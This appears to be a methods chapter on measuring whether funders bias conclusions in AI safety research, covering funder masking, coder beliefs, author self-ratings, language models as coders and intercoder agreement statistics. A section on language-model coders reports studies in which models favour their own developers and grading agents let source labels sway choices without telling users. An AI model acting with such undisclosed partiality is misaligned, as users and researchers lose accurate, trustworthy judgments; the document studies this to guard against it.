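After adjustment, studies with a tie had 23.1 times the odds of a supportive conclusion (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 71.5). The abstract doesn't mention removing product names or asking the reviewers to guess who had paid. If company scientists have their own terms for the products, the reviewers could have used those terms to identify many of the ties.

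Even so, guessing is a poor explanation for a gap this large. Suppose 60% of the conclusions in each group were favorable, as in the whole sample. To produce the table, the reviewers would have had to miscode about 73% of the industry studies' other conclusions as favorable and about 66% of the independent studies' favorable conclusions as something else. Misreading that many abstracts is implausible. But an AI safety study may need to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and the coder at the start of this section produced one by misreading 5% of the papers.

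The table also shows why publishing the counts helps. The abstract says the "large majority" of studies without a tie oppose the products, but only 47% do.

### Coders who disagree about AI

Masking does nothing about coders' own beliefs, which can also decide how they read an unclear paper.

The first step is to measure coders' own views on AI before training begins, because coders may adjust their answers once they know what the study is for. A short questionnaire is enough. It can ask how likely they think an AI-caused catastrophe is this century, what their median date for AGI is, and whether they think current alignment methods are adequate. Coders should also list any jobs, grants or donations that connect them to AI companies or safety groups.

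If a coder's beliefs affect every funder's papers equally, much of the error cancels when the analyst compares funders. Suppose a worried coder marks one in ten non-alarming papers as alarming, regardless of funder. Then 55% of A's papers and 55% of B's look alarming, and the gap is still zero. But if the worried coder reads only A's papers and an unworried coder, who makes the opposite mistake, reads B's, the shares are again 55% and 45%. The false odds ratio of 1.5 returns, even though neither coder knew the funder. This could easily happen by accident if each coder picks the topics they know best.

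So every text should go to a pair of coders from opposite camps, with texts assigned at random. On a shared subset, perhaps 200 texts, all the coders should work independently so that the analyst can compare agreement within each camp and between camps. Here is an invented result for four coders:

| Pair | Same direction code |
|---|---|
| Two worried coders | 88% |
| Two unworried coders | 86% |
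| One from each camp (average of four pairs) | 74% |

Coders who share a view of AI still disagree on 12% to 14% of the texts because some texts are hard to code. The rate is about 13 percentage points higher between coders with opposing views, and that difference seems to come from their beliefs. The analyst should check which coder gave the more alarming code each time the camps disagreed. If it was nearly always the worried coder, the analyst can usually find which codebook rule is too loose by reading those texts.

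Coders can discuss their disagreements, but the file should keep the codes they gave beforehand, since the more confident person often wins a discussion. The analyst can then calculate the funding gap separately for coders who are worried about AI and those who aren't. If the two gaps are similar, the coders' beliefs about AI are unlikely to explain them.

### Asking the authors

Recruiting both camps isn't always possible, and a study whose coders all come from one camp needs an outside check. The best-known example of such a study is from climate science. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) rated 11,944 abstracts published from 1991 to 2011 by their position on whether humans are causing global warming. The raters saw only titles and abstracts, but they were hardly neutral about the answer, since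 they were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against human-caused warming (dana1981 and Cook, 2013).

Cook and colleagues therefore asked scientists to rate their own papers. About 14% of those they contacted did so. The team's poster gives the authors' figures for endorsing and rejecting, and the remainder took no position:

| | Raters, from abstracts | Authors, from their own papers |
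|---|---|---|
| Endorsed human-caused warming | 32.6% | 62% |
| Rejected it | 0.7% | 2% |
| No position or uncertain | 66.7% | About 36% |
| Endorsed, among those with a position | 97.1% | 97.2% |

The two sources agree almost perfectly on the last row, the result that made the study famous. They disagree a lot about how many papers took a position at all, partly because an author knows the whole paper and the rater saw only the abstract. A funding study that codes only abstracts should likewise expect too many neutral codes, and should check whether some funders' abstracts leave out more than others'.

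The main critic, the economist Richard Tol, argued in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) that the sample was unrepresentative and the ratings were poor, and that correcting for the raters' errors would lower the figure to about 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that October that his correction implied roughly 300 more papers rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had found. The self-ratings support Cook's side, because people with no part in the rating project arrived at nearly the same percentage. They don't settle the dispute, since the scientists who responded may differ from those who didn't.

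For AI safety papers, the analyst could send authors the same question the coders answered, with the same reference point, and compare the answers by funder. Suppose coders rate 70% of a philanthropy's papers and 40% of a developer's as alarming, while the papers' own authors rate 55% and 42% that way. The gap between funders shrinks from 30 points to 13. Either the coders read too much alarm into the philanthropy's papers, or the researchers it funds play down their conclusions when asked. Authors know who pays them, so their ratings can check the coders' ratings but not replace them. Cook (2013) put the self-ratings online so that others could examine them, and an AI study should do the same with the names removed.

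### Language models as coders

A language model has no career in AI safety and can read 10,000 abstracts overnight. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit (2026) supports using these models and writes that a researcher can now do in days, for hundreds of dollars, analyses of political texts that once cost millions. The models' scores diverged from experts' on issues such as decentralization, where parties avoid stating unpopular positions. He thinks this divergence reveals something about the parties rather than a flaw in the method. It might even be an advantage when coding the direction of conclusions, because the code should reflect what the text states, not what an expert knows about its author.

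Problems arise when researchers test hypotheses with the codes. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 text-coding tasks from published social science, with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human codes and once with a model's. Most of these tests compared how often two groups of texts got a certain code, as a funding study does.

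The best models led to a different conclusion from the human codes about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. Codes from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human codes showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human codes showed and reversed the direction of another 4%. High accuracy did not reliably prevent these errors. On one task, a model and prompt that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still had an error risk of 50% for the hypotheses.

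A researcher who wanted a particular answer could almost always get it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to about 70%. When funders want opposite answers, an analyst paid by one of them would have a lot of freedom to produce the answer that funder prefers.

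These figures probably overstate the danger in some ways. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it and the human-coded one fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so a tiny change in a borderline case counts as a full error. The models they tested are also well behind the best available now. On the other hand, they removed texts on which human coders disagreed, and a funding study is most at risk when texts are ambiguous.

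Masking matters at least as much when models do the coding as when people do. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the party experiment with four models from OpenAI and Meta, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive code by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a negative one by 17.2 points. The center parties' names also affected the models' codes, though not the human coders'. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't help. The party names had no consistent effect on codes for less divisive topics, but AI risk is divisive, and its funders have well-known positions.

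#### Do models favor their developers?

If Anthropic funds a paper and Claude codes it, there is a further worry. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favorable the answers were. They measured partiality on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that a model is entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the rest:

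| Developer | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The result about the models that did the scoring is more relevant to coding a text than the result about discussing a scandal. Finke and Casper didn't tell these judges which model had written an answer, and they found no sign that the judges were partial.

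Graders' bias seems to come from knowing the source. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models at random, so a fair grader would choose each name 25% of the time. On math proofs, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 chose the answer labeled as Claude's older Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labeled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. An agent running on GPT-5.4 favored the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on the proofs. Neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its choices.

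Asking the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in the Claude agent but not in the GPT agent. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, which kept the labels out of view, removed it in both. For coding, the funder should therefore be deleted from the file rather than left in with a request that the model disregard it.

Betley and colleagues also found that some models' forecasts shift with the company mentioned. Claude models gave a lower chance that the AI bubble will burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering another company. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude first, so the results can't rank developers. Neither study tested whether models code safety papers in their developer's favor. Deleting names may not be enough if the paper was in the model's training data.

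An analyst can test for favoritism by having two developers' models code both developers' papers. Suppose the shares coded alarming are:

| | Developer X's papers | Developer Y's papers |
|---|---|---|
| X's model | 40% | 50% |
| Y's model | 46% | 44% |

X's model gives a figure 6 points lower than Y's model on X's papers and 6 points higher on Y's. If X's model just had a higher threshold for coding conclusions as alarming, its figures would be lower in both columns. At least one of the models is therefore coding its own developer's papers more leniently. Human coders have to determine which, because the table can't show it.

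### A protocol for using models

With a few hundred papers, people can code everything. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human codes alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model codes without a correction. Models are worth using when there are thousands of claims, such as 1,000 each from developers, philanthropies and the comparison group.

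1. Before any coding, publicly register the models, their exact versions, the prompts and the rule for combining their answers. Use models from at least two developers, and if possible one whose developer funded none of the papers.
2. Draw 150 claims at random from each group. Pairs of human coders from opposite camps code these from masked texts.
3. Use 50 of the 150 to improve the prompt. Keep the other 100 untouched until the prompt is final.
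4. Give the models the same masked texts, each in a fresh session, and repeat the run several times. Ask them to guess the funder in a separate session.
5. On the 100 held-back claims from each group, count the models' errors by funder and by direction. Overall accuracy isn't enough, since the biased coder at the start of this section was 95% accurate.
6. Correct each group's share by the error found in its held-back claims.
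7. Publish the human-only result, the corrected result and the result from every registered combination of model and prompt.

Suppose the models call 55% of the philanthropies' claims alarming and 45% of the developers'. In the held-back sample, the models wrongly marked five of the philanthropies' 100 claims as alarming and five of the developers' 100 as reassuring. The correction subtracts five points from the philanthropies' share and adds five to the developers', so both become 50% and the 10-point gap disappears.

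The corrected gap has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 points for the held-back human codes alone. Using the models roughly halves the uncertainty, which is useful but much less than one might expect from 3,000 codes. Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate corrections. Both reduced false positives to the intended level but missed many more real differences, raising the miss rate by as much as 60 percentage points in some cases. If a corrected analysis finds no funding effect, the analyst should report how large an effect it could have missed.

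## Measuring agreement and what disagreement does to the result

The simplest measure of interrater agreement is the percentage of claims to which two coders gave the same code, but it can make poor coding look acceptable. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of two observers, Meg and Owen, who each sort ten items into categories 0 and 1. They agree on six items, but 14 of their 20 codes are 0s, so they would still agree about 56% of the time if the codes were shuffled at random. Their Krippendorff's alpha is 0.095, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

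Expert judgments have the same problem. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* cites a panel that reviewed whether a group of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two members who each called 80% of cases appropriate at random would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the lower figures could be worse than guessing.

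The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The main coefficients all have this form. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in whether a near miss earns any credit.

### Five measures on one table

Suppose two coders classify the same 100 claims:

| | Coder 2: reassuring | Coder 2: neutral | Coder 2: alarming | Total |
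|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: reassuring | 20 | 6 | 2 | 28 |
| Coder 1: neutral | 5 | 15 | 6 | 26 |
| Coder 1: alarming | 1 | 7 | 38 | 46 |
| Total | 26 | 28 | 46 | 100 |

They agree on the 73 claims along the diagonal (20 + 15 + 38), so percent agreement is 73%.

**Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, estimates chance agreement by assuming that the two coders assign codes independently, each at their own rates. Both would choose "reassuring" 0.28 × 0.26 of the time, "neutral" 0.26 × 0.28 and "alarming" 0.46 × 0.46. These add up to 0.357. Observed agreement is 0.73, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.357) ÷ (1 − 0.357), or 0.58.

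**Weighted kappa**, introduced in Cohen's *Weighted kappa* (1968), gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a three-point scale, "neutral" against "alarming" counts as half a point and "reassuring" against "alarming" counts as zero. The 24 one-step disagreements therefore raise observed agreement from 73% to 85%. The same credit raises chance agreement to 55.4%, so weighted kappa is 0.66. Quadratic weights, which give three quarters of a point for a one-step miss, produce 0.74. The analyst should pick the weights before seeing any codes, because otherwise it's tempting to pick the ones that give a higher kappa.

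**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected between codes drawn at random from a single pool of everyone's codes. Here the pool contains 54 reassuring codes, 54 neutral and 92 alarming. Two random draws would differ 64.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.646, or 0.58. If the analyst treats the codes as ordered, alpha rises to 0.74.

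**Gwet's AC1** rests on a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that coders know the right code for some items and guess at random on the rest, so only the guesses can produce agreement by luck. Nobody can see which codes were guesses. Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the codes are spread, on the reasoning that guessing would spread them out. If π<sub>k</sub> is the average share of items that the coders put in category k, and there are q categories, then

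chance agreement = Σ π<sub>k</sub>(1 − π<sub>k</sub>) ÷ (q − 1).

For this table the shares are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, chance agreement is 0.32, and AC1 is 0.60.

| Measure | What counts as chance | Where it fits | This table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | A first look at any data | 73% |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder assigns codes at random, at that coder's own rates | Two coders, unordered codes, no gaps | 0.58 |
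| Weighted kappa | The same, with partial credit | Two coders, ordered codes, no gaps | 0.66 linear, 0.74 quadratic |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Random draws from everyone's codes | Any number of coders, any scale, missing codes allowed | 0.58 unordered, 0.74 ordered |
| Gwet's AC1 | Random guesses on an estimated share of items | Two or more coders, unordered codes | 0.60 |

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also describes AC2, a weighted version of AC1 for ordered codes.

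#### Choosing among them

Zhao (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, notes that alpha has long dominated in communication studies and kappa in other fields. Alpha is the more practical choice for an AI safety study, because different pairs of coders will read different papers and some coders will always miss a few. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers code 12 items but leave seven of the 48 cells empty. Alpha is calculated from pairs of codes for the same item, so an item with only one code drops out. For this example, alpha is 0.74 if the codes are names, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are numbers with equal spacing.

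A missing code must mean that the coder didn't assess the question. In the scheme for alignment methods, a coder leaves an entry blank when the authors didn't address the question. If one coder leaves the sufficiency entry blank and another enters −1, they disagree about what the paper claims. Alpha would ignore that disagreement if the file recorded the blank as missing, so "not addressed" should be its own category.

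Alpha is also preferable when the coders hold opposing views of AI, because kappa can rise when their disagreements all go one way. Suppose two coders agree on 70 of 100 claims, calling 40 alarming and 30 not alarming. If the 30 disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.39. If the worried coder says "alarming" in all 30, kappa rises to 0.44, because coders who use "alarming" at different rates would agree less often by chance. The higher score is misleading here, since one-way disagreement suggests that the coders' beliefs are affecting their codes. Alpha is 0.40 in both cases, because it estimates chance agreement from the two coders' pooled codes.

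### Reversals

In the table of 100 claims, most disagreements are between neutral and something else. Three are reversals, meaning that one coder marked the claim alarming and the other marked it reassuring. Percent agreement and kappa count those three the same as any other disagreement. Here is a second pair of coders for comparison:

| | Coder 4: reassuring | Coder 4: neutral | Coder 4: alarming | Total |
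|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 3: reassuring | 17 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Coder 3: neutral | 3 | 20 | 3 | 26 |
| Coder 3: alarming | 6 | 4 | 36 | 46 |
| Total | 26 | 28 | 46 | 100 |

These two also agree on 73 claims, and their totals match the first pair's, so kappa is again 0.58. But they have 13 reversals. Linearly weighted kappa falls from 0.66 to 0.55, so a reader might suspect a problem but couldn't identify it from that drop alone.

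The 13 reversals could badly distort the result when funders prefer opposite answers. The overall totals don't reveal this problem, because each coder calls 46 claims alarming. Suppose a funder who prefers alarm paid for the seven claims that Coder 3 called reassuring and Coder 4 called alarming, and a funder who prefers reassurance paid for the six that went the other way. All 13 conclusions would then go against their funders' preferences by Coder 3's codes and match them by Coder 4's. If every funder had wanted the same answer, as most drug sponsors do, the seven and the six would nearly have cancelled out instead of adding up. Opposed funding of all 13 is the worst case, but the kappa of 0.58 doesn't rule it out.

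A disagreement between neutral and alarming does less harm than a reversal, where coders choose opposite directions. It moves a conclusion between "suits the funder" and "neither". The analyst can check how much the result depends on such disagreements by leaving out the neutral codes, but this doesn't help with reversals.

The study should report reversals separately, both as a share of all claims and as a share of the claims to which both coders gave a direction. The first pair of coders gave opposite directions to 3 of 100 claims, or 3 of the 61 to which both gave a direction (5%). The second pair did so for 13 of 66 (20%). A confidence interval also helps, because 3 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

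Weighted kappa doesn't separate reversals from other disagreements of the same size, even on the five-point scale for risk claims. Codes of −1 and +1 lose the same credit as codes of 0 and +2, because both pairs are two steps apart, even though only the first pair is a reversal. On the six-point scale from the antipsychotic study, a single step from 3 to 4 changed which drug the abstract favored.

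A low kappa can also make usable ratings look unreliable. That study's kappa was 0.44 for exact scores, but its raters agreed perfectly on which side was favored, which was all the study needed. A reader who saw only the 0.44 might have dismissed the ratings. AI safety coders who use a five-point scale should likewise report one figure for agreement on the full scale and another for agreement on the sign.

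### When nearly every paper says the same thing

Kappa can be low for coders who agree almost all the time. Both of these invented pairs classify 100 claims as either alarming or reassuring, and both agree on 90:

| | Lopsided literature | Balanced literature |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say alarming | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first says alarming | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says alarming | 5 | 5 |
| Both say reassuring | 5 | 45 |
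| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 18% | 50% |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided literature, each coder calls 90% of claims alarming, and two people doing that at random would agree 82% of the time. Because chance agreement is so high, ten disagreements sharply lower the chance-corrected score. Alpha is low for the same reason, at 0.45.

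This could easily happen in AI safety, where papers that test whether safeguards can be broken mostly report that they can. A study that coded only those papers would have a table like the first.

#### Does AC1 fix the problem or hide it?

Gwet thinks kappa can be too low even when raters agree often. In one of his examples, two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, or 94.4%, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, comes out slightly negative. He argues that kappa and pi are calculated as if any rating could be a guess, when raters who agree that often probably guess rarely. He also ran simulations in which 95% of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed at random 5% of the time. Kappa averaged 32% to 39% below what he defined as the true reliability, while his own coefficient, AC1, was within 1% of it.

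Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that the simulations are not a fair comparison, because Gwet derived his "true" value from the same model of guessing as AC1. They add that for two categories his chance term, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. It shrinks as the split between the categories becomes more uneven, whereas accidental agreement grows. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the AC1 chance term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify at random.

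In their most damaging example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative one. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76. By the same formulas, two coders who each labeled a random 90% of claims alarming without reading them would score about 0.78 on AC1.

In Gwet's example, one rater found two negative cases and the other found five, with none in common. Whether their 94.4% agreement is impressive depends on whether the negative cases matter.

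The two invented tables partly support both sides. Coders who each classify 94.7% of claims correctly, and make their mistakes independently, would produce the balanced table if half the claims were truly alarming and the lopsided one if about 95% were. So the drop in kappa from 0.80 to 0.44 doesn't mean that the coders got worse, which supports Gwet. But in the lopsided literature only about five claims are truly reassuring, and each coder marks ten that way. Kappa is low because half of each coder's "reassuring" codes are wrong.

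The rare category usually matters in a funding study, because the few papers that contradict the rest may come mostly from one funder. AC1 is therefore the wrong headline figure, though reporting it alongside kappa or alpha does no harm. The most useful addition is agreement by category. In the lopsided table, 10 of the two coders' combined 20 reassuring codes matched (50%), compared with 170 of their 180 alarming codes (94%). Publishing the table's four cells lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

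Alpha has critics too. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* describes a dispute that began in 2013, when Zhao, Liu and Deng reviewed 22 agreement measures and concluded that all of them make unrealistic assumptions about coders, alpha most of all. Krippendorff replied that most of their discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language." No coefficient is generally accepted, which is another reason to publish the cells.

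### What ordinary mistakes do to a funding effect

A coder who is influenced by the funder's name can create an effect that isn't there. Coding mistakes unrelated to the funder usually make a real effect harder to detect.

Suppose 70 of funder A's 100 papers are truly alarming, compared with 30 of funder B's 100. The odds ratio is (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.4. Suppose also that the coders correctly classify 85% of the alarming papers (sensitivity) and 85% of the others (specificity), regardless of funder.

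| | Truly alarming, coded alarming | Not alarming, coded alarming | Total coded alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 59.5 of 70 | 4.5 of 30 | 64 |
| Funder B | 25.5 of 30 | 10.5 of 70 | 36 |

The odds ratio is now (64/36) ÷ (36/64), or about 3.2. In general,

apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity),

which is also the expression Gwet uses for how often a rater gives a positive rating. Subtracting one funder's share from the other's shows that the gap shrinks by a factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1. Here that is 0.7, so a gap of 40 points becomes 28. To detect the smaller gap as reliably, the study needs roughly twice as many papers.

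An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can also work the formula backwards. For funder A, (0.64 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 gives the original 0.70. But the two rates have to come from claims whose correct codes are known, and agreement between coders doesn't show which codes are correct.

#### Three categories can behave differently

With a neutral category, coding mistakes unrelated to the funder can create a gap between funders in the share of papers coded as alarming or reassuring. Suppose funders A and B each have 100 papers, 30 of them truly alarming. A's other 70 are 60 neutral and 10 reassuring, while B's are 10 neutral and 60 reassuring. If the coders' only mistake is to mark a fifth of neutral papers as alarming, they will count 42 alarming papers for A and 32 for B.

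The coders treated both funders alike, yet a 10-point gap appeared because A had more neutral papers for them to misread. The gap reflects a real difference in how many reassuring papers the funders have, but it would still mislead anyone who looked only at the alarming share. Publishing the coders' full table of disagreements next to the three shares makes the problem much easier to spot.

### Two coders can share a mistake

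If the coders in the 85% example err independently, they'll both be right on 72.25% of papers and both wrong on 2.25%, so they'll agree on 74.5%. Since half of the 200 papers are truly alarming, kappa across both funders is 0.49. If the coders instead make exactly the same mistakes, they'll agree on every paper and kappa will be 1.0, but the codes will be no more accurate and the odds ratio will still be 3.2 instead of 5.4.

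Coders commonly share mistakes because they learn from the same codebook and often from the same trainer. If a rule told them to count every "we cannot rule out" as alarming, they would agree very closely on codes that were wrong. Two runs of one language model will also repeat each other's errors, so they should never replace two coders.

To estimate accuracy, the study needs a check set of perhaps 100 claims, coded by people who didn't help write the codebook. Experts from both sides of the AI risk debate could read the full papers and settle each code together, dropping any claim on which they can't agree. Dropping the disputed claims makes the set easier than average, so the accuracy figure is likely to be a bit high, but it's still better evidence of validity than any value of kappa.

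### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers describe their kappa with labels from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the scale as poor for values of zero or below, slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guideline.

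The labels are least useful when the literature is lopsided. Equally skilled coders got "moderate" in one 90% table and "substantial" in the other. AC1 would raise the "moderate" to "almost perfect", which is why Vach and Gerke say the labels should not be used with AC1. They trace this use back at least to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses in 67 patients that Gwet co-wrote.

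Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* is stricter, advising researchers to rely only on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures are also conventions, and he says the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

In a funding study, part of the effect of coder disagreement on the result can be calculated. Suppose a study codes equal numbers of papers from funders A and B, and 70% of A's papers and 30% of B's truly reach a given conclusion. If coders are equally accurate on papers that do and don't reach it, and err independently, kappa is (2a − 1)², where a is each coder's accuracy. The measured gap between funders is then the true gap multiplied by 2a − 1, which is the square root of kappa.

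| Kappa | Accuracy of each coder | Shares appear as | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 70% and 30% | 5.4 |
| 0.80 | 95% | 68% and 32% | 4.5 |
| 0.67 | 91% | 66% and 34% | 3.9 |
| 0.49 | 85% | 64% and 36% | 3.2 |
| 0.21 | 73% | 59% and 41% | 2.1 |

As agreement falls, an effect gradually becomes harder to detect, with no sharp change at 0.80 or 0.61. An effect this large would still be detectable with only "fair" agreement in a decent sample, but a small one might not be. Detecting a true gap of 10 points (55% and 45%) four times out of five takes about 390 papers from each funder with perfect coding, and about 800 with a kappa of 0.49. Before coding begins, a study should set its own minimum for agreement, based on the smallest gap it wants to detect and the number of papers it can collect. It should also set a maximum for reversals, since neither scale has a standard for them.

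### A reporting plan

#### Pilot rounds

Coders should practice on claims that won't be in the final sample. After each round, they compare codes, identify the rules that caused disagreements and revise the codebook. Once the number of reversals stops falling, the team freezes the codebook and measures agreement on fresh claims.

The report should include the number of rounds and every round's figures. Suppose a team runs five rounds of 100 claims and the coding never improves. Chance alone will make the best round's kappa about 0.08 higher than the true value, so a team that published only that round would overstate its coders' agreement.

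#### Agreement before discussion

The published agreement coefficient should be calculated from the codes that coders entered independently, before any discussion. Coders talk until they agree, so agreement after discussion is always near 100%, even when the codebook is unclear. The file should also record who changed their code in each discussion. If the coders who are unworried about AI risk changed theirs in 40 of 50 discussions, the final codes mostly reflect the worried coders' reading.

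#### A separate figure for each kind of claim

Risk claims, timelines and the four codes for alignment methods each need their own agreement coefficient, because pooling them can give a high coefficient to coding that is no better than chance. Suppose two coders know that risk papers are usually alarming and method papers usually reassuring, so they randomly mark 90% of risk papers and 10% of method papers as alarming. Within each kind, they agree 82% of the time, but only by chance, so kappa is 0. If equal numbers of both kinds are pooled, agreement is still 82%, but half of all codes are now alarming, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64.

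Each figure also needs a confidence interval. For the table of 100 claims at the start of this section, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.58 runs from about 0.45 to 0.71, so agreement could be either "moderate" or "substantial". With 300 claims, the margin would be about 0.08 either way.

In small samples, the usual variance formula for kappa can make confidence intervals much too narrow. In Gwet's simulation with 20 cases, 95% of them in one category, the formula put the variance at about a fifth of its real value, so intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be. With 100 cases, the formula was nearly right. Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula in popular software for Fleiss' kappa, a common choice with more than two coders, can't be used for confidence intervals.

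Claims from the same paper tend to be similarly easy or hard to code. The analyst can allow for this by resampling whole papers with replacement a few thousand times and recalculating alpha each time. The middle 95% of those values is the 95% confidence interval for alpha.

#### Funder preferences

The codes for funder preference (+1, 0, −1, "unclear" and "conflicting") have no single order, so unweighted alpha or kappa is a suitable measure of agreement. The unit should be one funder's preference on one kind of claim, since that is what the coders decide. If a single developer paid for 100 of 300 papers, using papers as the unit would count one agreement about that developer 100 times.

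A reversal is even more serious in this column, because it affects every paper the funder supported on that kind of claim. The report should list these cases by name instead of combining them into a percentage.

#### Splitting papers into claims

If one person marks the claims before anybody codes them, the coefficients don't measure whether another person would have picked the same sentences. A second person should independently mark a sample of the documents. Suppose the first finds 40 claims in ten documents, the second finds 44, and 33 are the same. Their overlap is 2 × 33 ÷ (40 + 44), or 79%. Kappa can't be used here because there's no natural count of the claims that both people left out. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for a version of alpha designed for dividing up continuous material.

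The analyst should also code the 18 claims that only one person found. If most of them are alarming, the result depends partly on who marked the claims.

#### Dates

Two coders who enter forecast dates of 2040 and 2041 have nearly agreed. Alpha can take this into account by using the squared distance between codes, but if distance is measured in years, one remote date can hide disagreement about the others. Suppose two coders read six forecasts made in 2025. They agree on 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2050. The sixth forecast is "within thirty years", which one coder enters as 2040 and the other as 2055. Alpha, calculated from squared differences in years, is 0.78. If they also agree on a seventh forecast, for the year 3000, alpha rises to 0.9999, although they still disagree by 15 years on the sixth.

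The ratio version of Krippendorff's alpha works better if the coders convert each date to a wait from the year of the forecast. It measures the distance between waits c and k as ((c − k) ÷ (c + k))², so a five-year difference matters more when the waits are short. This fits the timing code, which also defines earlier and later as a share of the remaining time. Alpha is then 0.92 without the remote date and 0.96 with it. The report should also give the share of dates that differ by more than 10% of the wait, which is easier to picture than any version of alpha. It should give a separate coefficient for the earlier, same or later code, because the funding analysis uses that code.

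#### Contested claims

Some claims will stay contested however long the coders talk. The main analysis can use the discussed codes, but a second one should leave these claims uncertain. Suppose the coders' original codes were:

| | Both said alarming | Both said not alarming | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A's 100 claims | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Funder B's 100 claims | 35 | 45 | 20 |

If the analyst drops the contested claims, A's alarming share is 69% and B's is 44%, a gap of 25 points. Counting half of each group's contested claims as alarming gives 65% and 45%, a gap of 20. The gap grows to 40 points if all of A's contested claims are counted as alarming and none of B's are, and it falls to zero if the reverse is done.

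The extremes are unlikely, but a reader who suspects that the coders settled A's hard cases one way and B's the other needs to see them. The data in this example can't rule that out, because the whole gap could come from the 40 contested claims. If each funder had only five contested claims, and splitting them evenly still gave a gap of 20 points, the gap would stay between 15 and 25 points however anyone coded them.
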